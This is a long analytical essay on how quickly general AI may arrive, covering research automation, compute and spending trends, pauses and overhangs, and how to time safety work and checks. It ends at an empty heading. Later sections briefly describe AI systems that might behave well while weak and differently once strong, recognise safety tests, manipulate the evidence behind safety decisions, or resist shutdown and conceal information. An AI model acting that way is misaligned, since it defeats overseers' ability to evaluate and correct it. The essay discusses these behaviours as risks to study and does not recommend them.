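People still do the most important parts of model training. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to those parts by itself, although researchers spoke of "signs of life". Lifland and colleagues nevertheless expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the best human researchers in the world and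 no AI. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

Zvi Mowshowitz found the size of these revisions odd. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, yet six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Anthropic itself had reported at least 1.5 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns that small differences in acceleration can move an exponential forecast by years.

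Forecasts have shortened quickly. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) said that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. If the 27-hour time horizon of the best public models keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach three months of full-time work, about 500 hours, some 15 months from now. But models would then succeed only half the time on well-specified tasks of that length. Three-month research projects are seldom well specified, and a company would want a higher success rate.

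Paul Christiano, the leading defender of gradual progress, is among those who now expect very rapid change. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. He now sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. His view is consistent with his older argument that weaker AI would come first and already matter a great deal, since weaker AI is what has been speeding up the research. That argument is also compatible with the later steps following one another within weeks.

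### How long from partial to full automation?

Tom Davidson's 2023 model covers the wider economy as well as the research loop. It tracks spending on AI, chip prices and software efficiency. In the model, AI takes over research tasks one by one as it becomes able to do them.

Davidson's forecast of about three years from 20% to full automation depends mainly on how much harder full automation is than 20% automation. Suppose it takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. At tenfold growth a year, the transition would take four years without any help from AI. If AI doubled the pace halfway through, the first hundredfold increase would take two years and the second would take one, for a total of three. If the gap were only a hundredfold, the transition would take at most two years. We have no good way to measure the gap in advance, and it could differ between writing software and running a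 hospital.

METR's finding fits this picture fairly well. Davidson's loop starts to matter while people still do most jobs, so research should roughly double in speed before the economy looks very different. But the model describes what AI *could* do. If employers wait a few years to reorganise, the visible change would take longer than the technical one.

Genewein and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, describe four routes from general AI to superintelligence: making the same kind of system larger, finding a new kind, combining many AI agents into a collective, and recursive self-improvement. All four could happen at once. They give no date, and their analysis depends on how much ability each extra unit of effective compute adds, which Davidson's model has to assume. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only steady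 progress, but if ability rises in proportion to compute, it grows exponentially too. Recursive self-improvement could make growth faster in either case.

They also describe a change that needs no further progress at the frontier. Better chips and more efficient software should cut the cost of running a given AI workload at least fourfold each year. After *t* years, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost:

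$1 billion ÷ 4^*t*

That is about $244,000 after six years and less than $1,000 after ten. A student could then afford what only a government or a giant company can afford today. The effects on society would keep spreading for years, even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues therefore doubt that general AI will bring a single step change, and think a series of transformative changes may be a better description.

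Ege Erdil expects a longer wait than Davidson's model suggests. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett argued that computing power would limit automated AI research, and that a researcher's job requires so many abilities that AI able to do all of it could already do much of the rest of the economy's work. On this view, by the time AI research no longer needs people, AI will already have transformed many other industries, and companies will have spent years collecting the data and building the data centers to make that possible.

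Erdil, who counts as a sceptic, gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. His median date for full automation was 2040. His remaining disagreement with Lifland and colleagues is largely about whether a company can automate the rest of research as quickly as it automated the coding. OpenAI's own figures give Erdil some support, since its agents succeed much less often at launching training runs than at monitoring them.

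### What AI researchers expected

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers in several surveys about the feedback argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, a majority in each survey thought there was at least "about an even chance" that the argument was broadly correct. "About an even chance" covered probabilities from 41% to 60%, so these majorities include many people who were unsure.

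Researchers were more cautious about speed in a separate question in the 2022 survey, which asked them to suppose that machines could already do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 60% chance within thirty years.

These answers are better evidence of what the field found plausible than of what will happen. The 2023 respondents' median dates for two milestones that sound almost the same were 69 years apart, so their views on such distant events were probably not very settled. They also answered before reasoning models existed, when an AI that helped build its successor was still hypothetical. By October 2026, Anthropic staff were describing daily work with such an AI.

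## Do leadership and money change the picture?

Much of AI's recent progress has come from rapidly growing budgets, so perhaps a rich enough company or government could reach general AI early by spending enough. That idea mixes three claims: that progress may need ever more money just to continue at its present rate, that a single enormous budget might produce a jump, and that good leadership may matter more than money, so that the best-led laboratory reaches general AI first whatever its rivals spend.

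### If the money stopped growing

The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and each dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance as a year earlier. Those two rates account for the whole rise:

3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

Estimates of gains in algorithmic efficiency are much rougher. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, all of about three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also counts training after the initial run, and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

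For a worked example, suppose that compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would have to supply the twelvefold gain that used to take a year. That would take:

ln 12 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.3 years

If compute were frozen, progress would continue at a little under half its former speed. A freeze on spending would slow progress less, because chips would keep getting better. With chips improving 1.49-fold a year and algorithms threefold, progress that used to take a year would take about 1.7 years.

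Both calculations assume that algorithms would improve just as fast without more compute, which is doubtful. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some ideas help only in large models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the source of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain that earlier work had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, removed one modern improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. For most of the improvements, it needed less than twice as much compute.

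Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they could explain a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of the doublings in that gain. This conflicts with the view of Genewein and colleagues that many small improvements produced most of the gain.

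If that is right, some of companies' "algorithmic" progress has come from applying a few old ideas to ever larger models, and a freeze on compute would end that part of it. If a freeze halved the pace of efficiency gains, progress that used to take a year would take about 4.5 years instead of 2.3. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million weights, and the conclusion depends on extending the curves at least a hundred-thousandfold. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks account for much of the gain. Models improved considerably in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains that more easily than scale does.

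### The limit around 2030

Spending can't keep growing like this for long. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI expects total investment in AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its chips, probably 15% to 20% between them at the end of 2025. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, a 20% share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

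After that, they could grow only as fast as the chip supply. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require companies to more than double their investment every year. Even doubling it each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of today's world output. Investors could hardly afford this unless AI was already making the economy grow much faster.

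Another source of growth in training compute, longer training runs, may run out sooner. Runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but Epoch AI estimates that around 2027 they will reach about nine months, beyond which a longer run no longer makes economic sense. If companies didn't make up for this with more chips, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

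According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, some people inside AI companies have concluded from this that general AI may arrive soon, during the present build-up. If it doesn't, they expect compute to grow more slowly after 2030, and there may be many years of modest improvements before it arrives. The post acknowledges that progress may depend less on compute than this argument assumes, since time horizons began to grow faster in 2024 even though growth in compute spending did not speed up. It predicted that the faster growth would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of training budgets, but METR had found no slowdown by November 2026.

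The end of rapid growth in spending would not stop progress either. Companies could keep adding chips with a constant budget, the chips would keep improving, and researchers would keep finding better methods. Training runs also have some room to grow before 2030. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the largest data centers then under discussion could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP (arithmetic operations). The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, so those data centers would allow runs 20 to 600 times larger.

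### What a sudden fortune would buy

The same figures show how far ahead of the trend a large budget could take someone. If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, a developer who suddenly had ten times as much training compute would be ahead by:

ln 10 ÷ ln 12 ≈ 0.93 years

That is about 11 months. The faster algorithms are improving, the less money matters, as the table shows for compute growing fourfold a year.

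| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a former year of progress if compute is frozen | Progress brought forward by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.0 years | 13 months |
| 3-fold | 2.3 years | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 1.6 years | 7 months |
| 50-fold | 1.4 years | 5 months |

None of these leads is close to the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity.

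Even 11 months is optimistic, because ten times the money doesn't immediately buy ten times the compute. Strong demand had already raised the price of renting AI chips by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and in that time the usual fourfold annual growth would have raised everyone's training compute about 16-fold.

AI developers got something close to a sudden increase in budget in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly sixfold that year, compared with 2.5-fold a year since. AI ability did not jump immediately. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising at the same pace until the first reasoning models appeared, and their lead came from a change in method.

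A government could spend much more. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire general AI. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what such a project might achieve if the government pooled the country's private AI resources. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American output and the Apollo programme about 0.8%. Apollo's share would be $244 billion a year today, and three years of spending at that level would pay for a 100-day training run of very roughly 10^29 FLOP.

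They also added up the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway and got a similar answer. By the end of 2027 the country would have the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, an Nvidia chip used as a common unit. Running them all in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. The gas-fired power stations already planned for 2027 could supply that much. Berg and Ho concluded that a national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's and two years ahead of schedule.

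If compute grows fourfold a year, it grows 16-fold in two years. But better algorithms would have brought part of the same progress in that time, so a 16-fold lead in compute equals only about 13 months of growth in effective compute, which counts both. The project might gain less in practice, because a war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for starting it, could cut off the supply of chips. Developers also normally work up to a very large training run through smaller ones, which take time however much money is available.

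The world's companies are now investing nearly $1 trillion a year in AI, about four times what the American government would spend on a national project with Apollo's share of economic output. Such a project could now contribute more by pooling computing power than by adding money. Berg and Ho estimated that bringing the country's AI computing under one organization would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, equal to about seven months of growth at twelvefold a year.

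The original Manhattan Project produced a jump, but its money went into using a newly discovered source of energy. Most AI spending buys more of what companies already have. A huge budget could turn a similar discovery in AI into a working system very quickly, but the jump would depend on the discovery.

### Similar budgets, different results

Only five companies have been able to spend the billions of dollars needed to develop a leading general-purpose model, and three of them had little to show for it by spring 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). The table shows this assessment alongside Epoch AI's tentative estimates of the computing power available to each company's AI laboratory.

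| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Position in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million | Joint leader |
| Anthropic | Probably 1 million or more | Joint leader |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 to 5 million | Behind the leaders |
| Meta | Perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million | Far behind |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Far behind |

Anthropic is the best evidence that how a lab is led matters. It reportedly spent only a little over 40% as much on cloud computing as OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025, yet it caught up. Meta's AI lab may have had about as much computing power as Anthropic, but Second Thoughts describes years of dysfunction and leadership changes there, and a failure to produce a leading general-purpose model.

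Meta was determined. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers enormous pay and delivered soup to some of them by hand. Elon Musk's xAI was even more determined. It built its first giant data center in just over four months, when 16 months would have been impressive, and carried out the largest publicly known training run. By May 2026 it had agreed to rent that data center and part of a second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. A forceful leader with plenty of money can get a data center built quickly, but xAI still did not produce a leading model.

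Anthropic has needed much smaller training runs. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. That is under a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4. The comparison somewhat understates the compute Anthropic needed, because it leaves out experiments and failed runs, and Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

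OpenAI's own models show the same contrast. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) named GPT-4.5 as one of the two largest pretraining runs then known, and found it not obviously much better than models trained with far less compute. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than the reasoning model o3 (0.876 versus 0.902), but it also scored lower on general ability (137 versus 149). OpenAI probably hadn't given GPT-4.5 much effective reinforcement learning, so its extra size was partly wasted.

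OpenAI's most important decision was to bet on scaling. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, and Google had far more computing power, but OpenAI went from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, in 2019 to GPT-3, with 175 billion, a year later. OpenAI recalls GPT-2 as arguably the first model that could consistently write coherent paragraphs, while GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples. Scaling wasn't the obvious path at the time. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who remembered that a few years earlier the way to general AI had seemed to be training agents from scratch in a wide range of games.

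The bet on scaling succeeded even though some of the guidance behind it was wrong. In 2020, Kaplan, then working with OpenAI, and his colleagues published scaling laws that led developers to make models too large for the amount of text they trained on. DeepMind corrected this in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023, assuming developers had been following the earlier advice. At a rate of twelvefold a year, that is about six months of progress.

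Other good decisions can be measured the same way. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at about 77-fold for 2017 compute levels, far above Christiano's guess of threefold. That advantage equals 21 months of progress at today's pace. The first reasoning models were 0.9 years ahead of the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the gain expected from ten times the compute. An excellent choice of method can therefore help more than a very large increase in budget, but even the best choices so far have brought progress forward by only a year or two.

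This way of judging leadership is flawed because people decide which companies were well led after seeing the results. Second Thoughts attributes the success of OpenAI and Anthropic to strong founding teams and well-chosen products, but also to luck. Early success then attracted investors and staff who made later success more likely. Five companies are too few to separate these causes. All five also had billions of dollars, so the comparison can't show that a brilliantly led laboratory could manage without that much money.

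### When one company is ahead

Good leadership may decide who reaches general AI first without making its arrival sudden for everyone else. Whether the arrival is sudden depends on how far ahead the leading developer is and how much of its work it keeps secret.

So far the leads have been short. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best model with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Microsoft's base model has roughly matched the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the overall lead has passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, as nostalgebraist notes.

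Secrecy can hide progress for a few months. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, recounts that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and, by Amodei's account, gave up much of a lead of several months as a result. METR's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, so a four-month delay can hide about one doubling on that measure. Outsiders would notice a step of that size, but it would not amount to general AI appearing suddenly.

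Several things could make leads longer. OpenAI and Anthropic are taking a growing share of the world's chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion, so it can afford many more chips. If some methods work much better at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, companies with less compute can copy them and still benefit less.

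AI-assisted research could make a lead of a few months matter far more. If a company six months ahead had AI that made its research ten times as fast, and its rivals had no comparable system, it would make as much progress in those six months as it would in five years at the present pace. Outsiders would see an extremely abrupt change. Money and leadership would matter most in this case, because a small advantage at the right moment would grow quickly.

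Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as such research and that nobody outside the company can check whether it keeps its promise. A legal rule with outside inspectors would answer part of this objection. It would also give rivals and regulators some time to learn about a model before the company used it to build the next one.

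### Could a pause store up a jump?

A large stock of unused resources can make progress faster once someone finds a use for them. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and chip factories could easily switch to designs for AI. Vast amounts of text already existed in digital form. Second Thoughts argues that these existing resources are a major reason for AI's rapid growth since then. By its count, the world's AI computing capacity has risen a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022.

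Some of the overhang remains, since the five leading laboratories were probably using less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. About 16 million H100 equivalents were then in operation. By Berg and Ho's arithmetic, all of them could carry out a training run of about 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, some 200 times larger than Grok 4's. This puts a rough upper limit of a little over two years of progress, at twelvefold a year, on what anyone could gain just by seizing every existing chip. A much better algorithm could gain far more from the same chips.

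A pause in AI development might add to the stock of unused computing power, known as an overhang. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out this argument and attributes it to OpenAI's leaders. If governments banned large training runs but factories kept making chips, computing power would accumulate. When the ban ended, developers could use it all at once, and AI abilities might suddenly exceed the safeguards in place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a smaller overhang as one reason to prefer that general AI come early and then develop slowly.

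Suppose a ban froze the largest training run for two years while the chips available for one went on growing fourfold a year. Developers could then make a run 16 times larger on the day the ban ended. If they had also kept improving their algorithms threefold a year, effective compute would rise by:

4² × 3² = 144

That is exactly two years of progress at twelvefold a year, so AI would return to the level it would have reached without the ban. This might take only as long as one large training run. The change would not be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' method, but it would seem very sudden to anyone used to two quiet years.

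If the ban had stopped research on algorithms as well, the jump would be 16-fold, equal to about 13 months of progress, and AI would still be 11 months behind where it would have been without the ban. A commenter on the post similarly guessed that a pause would gain six months now and lose three later. On these estimates, a pause gains time overall even with an overhang, but people get a longer wait beforehand and lose some of the later, faster-moving period. Whether that is better depends on what they could do with the time in each period.

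The argument also assumes that chips would keep accumulating. Governments could limit chip production too, and another commenter thought this would be easier than controlling software, because the supply chain is fragile and only a few companies would need to agree. If overhangs are dangerous, that is a reason against building chips as fast as possible, as OpenAI and its competitors have been doing. The stored computing power also wouldn't all be useful immediately. Companies have had trouble with large increases in scale before. For example, GPT-4.5's training run took longer and needed much more work than expected.

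Others reply that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. If progress depends on computing power, using up the overhang early could make it smoother. But if general AI needs an undiscovered algorithm, early spending would do little to prevent a jump, and might lead to the discovery sooner by funding more research.

OpenAI may have accidentally run a version of this experiment, if gw is right that its pretraining had stalled for two years before the steep fall in loss in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index showed no matching jump. Reinforcement learning had kept improving the models during the stall, so there was less general ability left to gain when pretraining advanced again. A complete ban on training would stop reinforcement learning too.

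Limiting only one part of AI training might lead to a sudden jump in capability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree not to pass certain levels of pretraining loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but, IT之家 reports, warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. If they spent several years improving those methods on models of a fixed size, they could apply them to much stronger base models as soon as the limit was lifted.

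The pauses companies have made are too short for much progress to accumulate. In 2026 OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic postponed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks. At twelvefold growth a year, effective compute rises by about a third in six weeks, and it would less than double even in the 90 days Amodei proposed.

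A much longer slowdown could happen without any agreement. If investment levels off around 2030 and general AI still hasn't arrived, the data centers built during the boom will remain, and people will use them mainly to run existing models. If someone then made a discovery like the one Byrnes expects, far more hardware would be available to use it from the first day than in 2026.

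## When should work on the risks be done?

People might lose control of general AI, criminals or governments might misuse it, and its owners might gain power over everyone else. If it grew out of current systems over many years, researchers could study these dangers as they appeared, but if it arrived suddenly, they would have to rely on the work they had already finished. A project that takes five years has to start at least five years before anyone needs the result, and nobody knows when that will be.

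It is tempting to wait for a clear sign that general AI is close. In the 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that there will be no sign that people agree on. The essay starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who gave students questionnaires to fill in and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. If each of the three had been as likely to act as a student sitting alone, the figure would have been:

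1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

The share of students who reported the smoke fell to 10% when each sat with two actors who ignored it. The students apparently saw calm faces around them and concluded that nothing was wrong. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. AI research produces many warning signs, but there is no event that everyone has agreed to treat as the alarm.

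Inventors can misjudge how close they are to success. Yudkowsky recalls that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky picked these examples with hindsight, and many other inventors have expected success far too soon. But the examples do show that an expert's doubts are weak evidence that there is still plenty of time.

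This argument doesn't depend on a jump. AI could improve smoothly, and people could still disagree until the end about what the improvement meant.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set triggers in advance for reconsidering their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. The best public models have a time horizon of 27 hours. Two working weeks is about 80 hours, which is 1.6 doublings away, or less than six months at the present pace. A trigger is only useful if people have also decided what to do when AI reaches it.

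### The case for waiting

People who start early may work on the wrong systems. When researchers expected general AI to come from agents trained in games, they had little reason to study how a chatbot might flatter its users. Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent much of the 2010s on mathematical questions about how an ideal agent should reason about itself and its successors. AI companies have found little use for that work in training language models.

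But early work can also prove useful for systems that nobody had in mind. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues trained game-playing programs and simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which looked better. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way. OpenAI later used the same basic method to make language models follow instructions, and then to train ChatGPT.

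A simple model shows how to weigh these two possibilities. Suppose early work is worth a fraction *q* of later work, because some of it will concern the wrong systems, and there is a probability *p* that general AI will arrive before anyone can do the later work. If each doubling of useful work is equally valuable, the best share of the work to do early is:

*p* ÷ (1 − *q*)

If the chance of a sudden arrival is 10% and early work is worth half as much as later work, the best share of work to do early is 20%. If early work is worth 80% as much, that share rises to 50%. The early share is larger than the chance of a sudden arrival because early work keeps some of its value even if general AI comes gradually. The model leaves out a great deal, but it shows that someone can think a sudden arrival is unlikely and expect much early work to be wasted, yet still want a substantial amount of it.

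A newer reason to wait is that later researchers will have better AI to help them. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, a year's work would take about five weeks. Gradual progress makes this more plausible, because very capable assistants would exist before general AI did.

The same assistants would also speed up the research that makes AI more capable, which would bring the deadline closer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, says that AI systems might by then be doing much of the analysis behind safety decisions and might be able to manipulate the evidence. Researchers therefore need a way to check an AI's safety work before they can hand much of that work over, and they have to develop the check without relying on the AI.

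### What gains most from an early start

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord asks which kinds of work are more valuable when done early. An existential risk is one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. Ord accepts that people know less about the form a danger will take the further away it is, which favors leaving research on specific risks until later. But he identifies several effects that favor starting other work early.

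Setting a course is one of these. The founders of a research field can change its direction with a few conversations, but once the field has journals, university departments and thousands of members, the same change may take decades. Similarly, it is easier for an AI company to design a data center with strong security than to add the security afterwards.

Learning and recruitment are also more useful when more time remains. Suppose a safety researcher has ten years left before general AI and spends the first year training two other people. All three then work for nine years, producing 27 person-years of research instead of the ten the researcher could have done alone. With only two years left, the same plan would produce three person-years instead of two. With one year left, the training would leave no time for research.

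Finally, some work consists of steps that must follow one another, which Ord calls serial depth. Adding people doesn't speed up this work much, so it can't make up for a late start. For example, a legislature has to pass a law before an agency can hire inspectors to enforce it, and the inspectors then need time to learn how AI companies work.

In 2014, Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on setting the course, improving their own skills and building up the field, and then move towards research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so by Ord's schedule research on specific risks should now have the larger share. The systems that need this research are also much easier to identify than they were in 2014.

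Some direct work never depended on knowing what general AI would look like. For example, stolen model weights are dangerous whatever method produced them, so a company can secure its computers without knowing whether general AI will appear suddenly. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. It could have looked for many of them years earlier.

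### Learning from current systems

If general AI develops gradually, developers can release a system, see how it fails and change the way they train the next one. This is how developers learned about many of the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI says it used to think of general AI as a single moment when systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It therefore treated early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to justify, and in 2019 it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2. It now sees the first general AI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

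Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), explicitly assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI abilities will not make large jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. Without this continuity, a safety method's success on this year's model would be little evidence that it would work on next year's.

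The assumption is about inputs, so it doesn't guarantee any particular amount of time. If AI increased the effective research effort tenfold and computing power kept pace, ten years' worth of inputs could go into AI in one year. Ability could still rise smoothly in relation to those inputs, but researchers would have a tenth of the time to learn from each system. Shah and colleagues assume that AI research might accelerate and that general AI might come soon, so they prefer safety methods that developers can quickly add to existing training.

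Even with enough time, people can learn from failures only if they survive and notice them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. It compares Yann LeCun, who expects developers to manage the dangers through gradual improvement and countermeasures, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do now. They differ on how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a serious failure. LeCun expects a long contest of attack and defense, as with spam filters, whereas Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a single mistake.

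Smooth progress settles only part of that dispute. An AI might behave well while it is too weak to gain anything by disobeying, then behave differently once it is strong enough. It might also recognize a safety test. Business Today's *‘Resist shutdown, conceal info’* reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders that this possibility significantly limits its ability to assess its models. Anthropic added that some abilities that emerge in training may go unnoticed until they have caused a serious incident after release. Developers can learn only from the failures they see, so a method that has fixed every known problem could still miss the most important one.

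### How much warning would there be?

METR's time horizon offers a rough estimate of how much time is left. 張 (2025), in *美智庫：AI模型每7個月能力翻倍 失控恐瓦解民主*, reports that METR researcher Megan Kinniment takes a month's work to be 167 hours. Kinniment thought that AI able to complete tasks of that length half the time could speed up its own development, and so become much harder to control. The number of doublings from 27 hours to 167 is:

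log₂(167 ÷ 27) ≈ 2.6

When Kinniment gave the interview in 2025, time horizons were doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 2.6 doublings would take about 18 months. At the more recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, they would take about nine and a half months, so AI would reach the one-month mark around September 2027. METR had expected something similar by about 2030.

A jump would shorten the wait:

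| Size of jump | Warning if horizons double every 7 months | Warning if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 9.5 months |
| One doubling | 11 months | 6 months |
| Two doublings | 4 months | 2 months |

At the faster rate, two doublings equal about seven months of progress, which is far short of a substantial discontinuity but would remove three quarters of the warning. The first reasoning models were about 0.9 years ahead of their trend, and an advance that far ahead of the present trend would remove all of the warning.

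People outside the AI companies would get even less warning, since they don't see unreleased models. If a company held back its best model for four months, the public's warning would shrink from nine and a half months to five and a half. If that model also made a jump worth two doublings, the public would find out only after AI had passed the mark.

These figures could also be too short, because an AI system needs to succeed only half the time, on well-specified tasks, to reach a given time horizon. A careful planner might therefore expect to have more than nine and a half months, but not rely on it. Sarma and colleagues consider the possibility that general AI arrives within one to four years. That would leave too little time for many of the preparations they describe, and they call the possibility "an argument for urgency".

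### Regular checks

Many safety policies depend on regular checks, and these assume that AI will not change too much from one check to the next. If time horizons double every *d* months, then in *t* months they grow by a factor of:

2^(*t*/*d*)

With *d* at 3.6, the factor is 1.8 after three months, 3.2 after six and ten after a year. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI starts to transform the world in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several indicators continuously, with a system designed to detect jumps as well as extend trends.

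A company can allow for growth between checks by acting before a model becomes dangerous. If it checks every six months, it has to act while models are still at least a factor of 3.2 below the dangerous level on this scale. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, a factor of 1.8 would have been enough, so a safety margin can become too small just because progress has sped up. A sudden jump equal to two doublings would multiply the required margin by four, to almost 13.

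Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It has also promised extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly, it has promised extra analysis within 30 days. These promises mean that analysis doesn't always have to wait for the next scheduled report, although the company still has to notice that a model is more dangerous.

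The August 2026 report shows how long the process can take. It came out in mid-August and covered models up to July 15. METR published its outside review on November 5, just over 16 weeks after that cutoff, and time horizons would have doubled once in the interval. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but those models were already out of date when it was published.

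Checks also need tests that are hard enough. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based evaluations of AI research ability had saturated by August. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish a small improvement from a very large one. Such tests would miss a large jump in ability, which is when early warning is most valuable.

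### Anthropic's alarm

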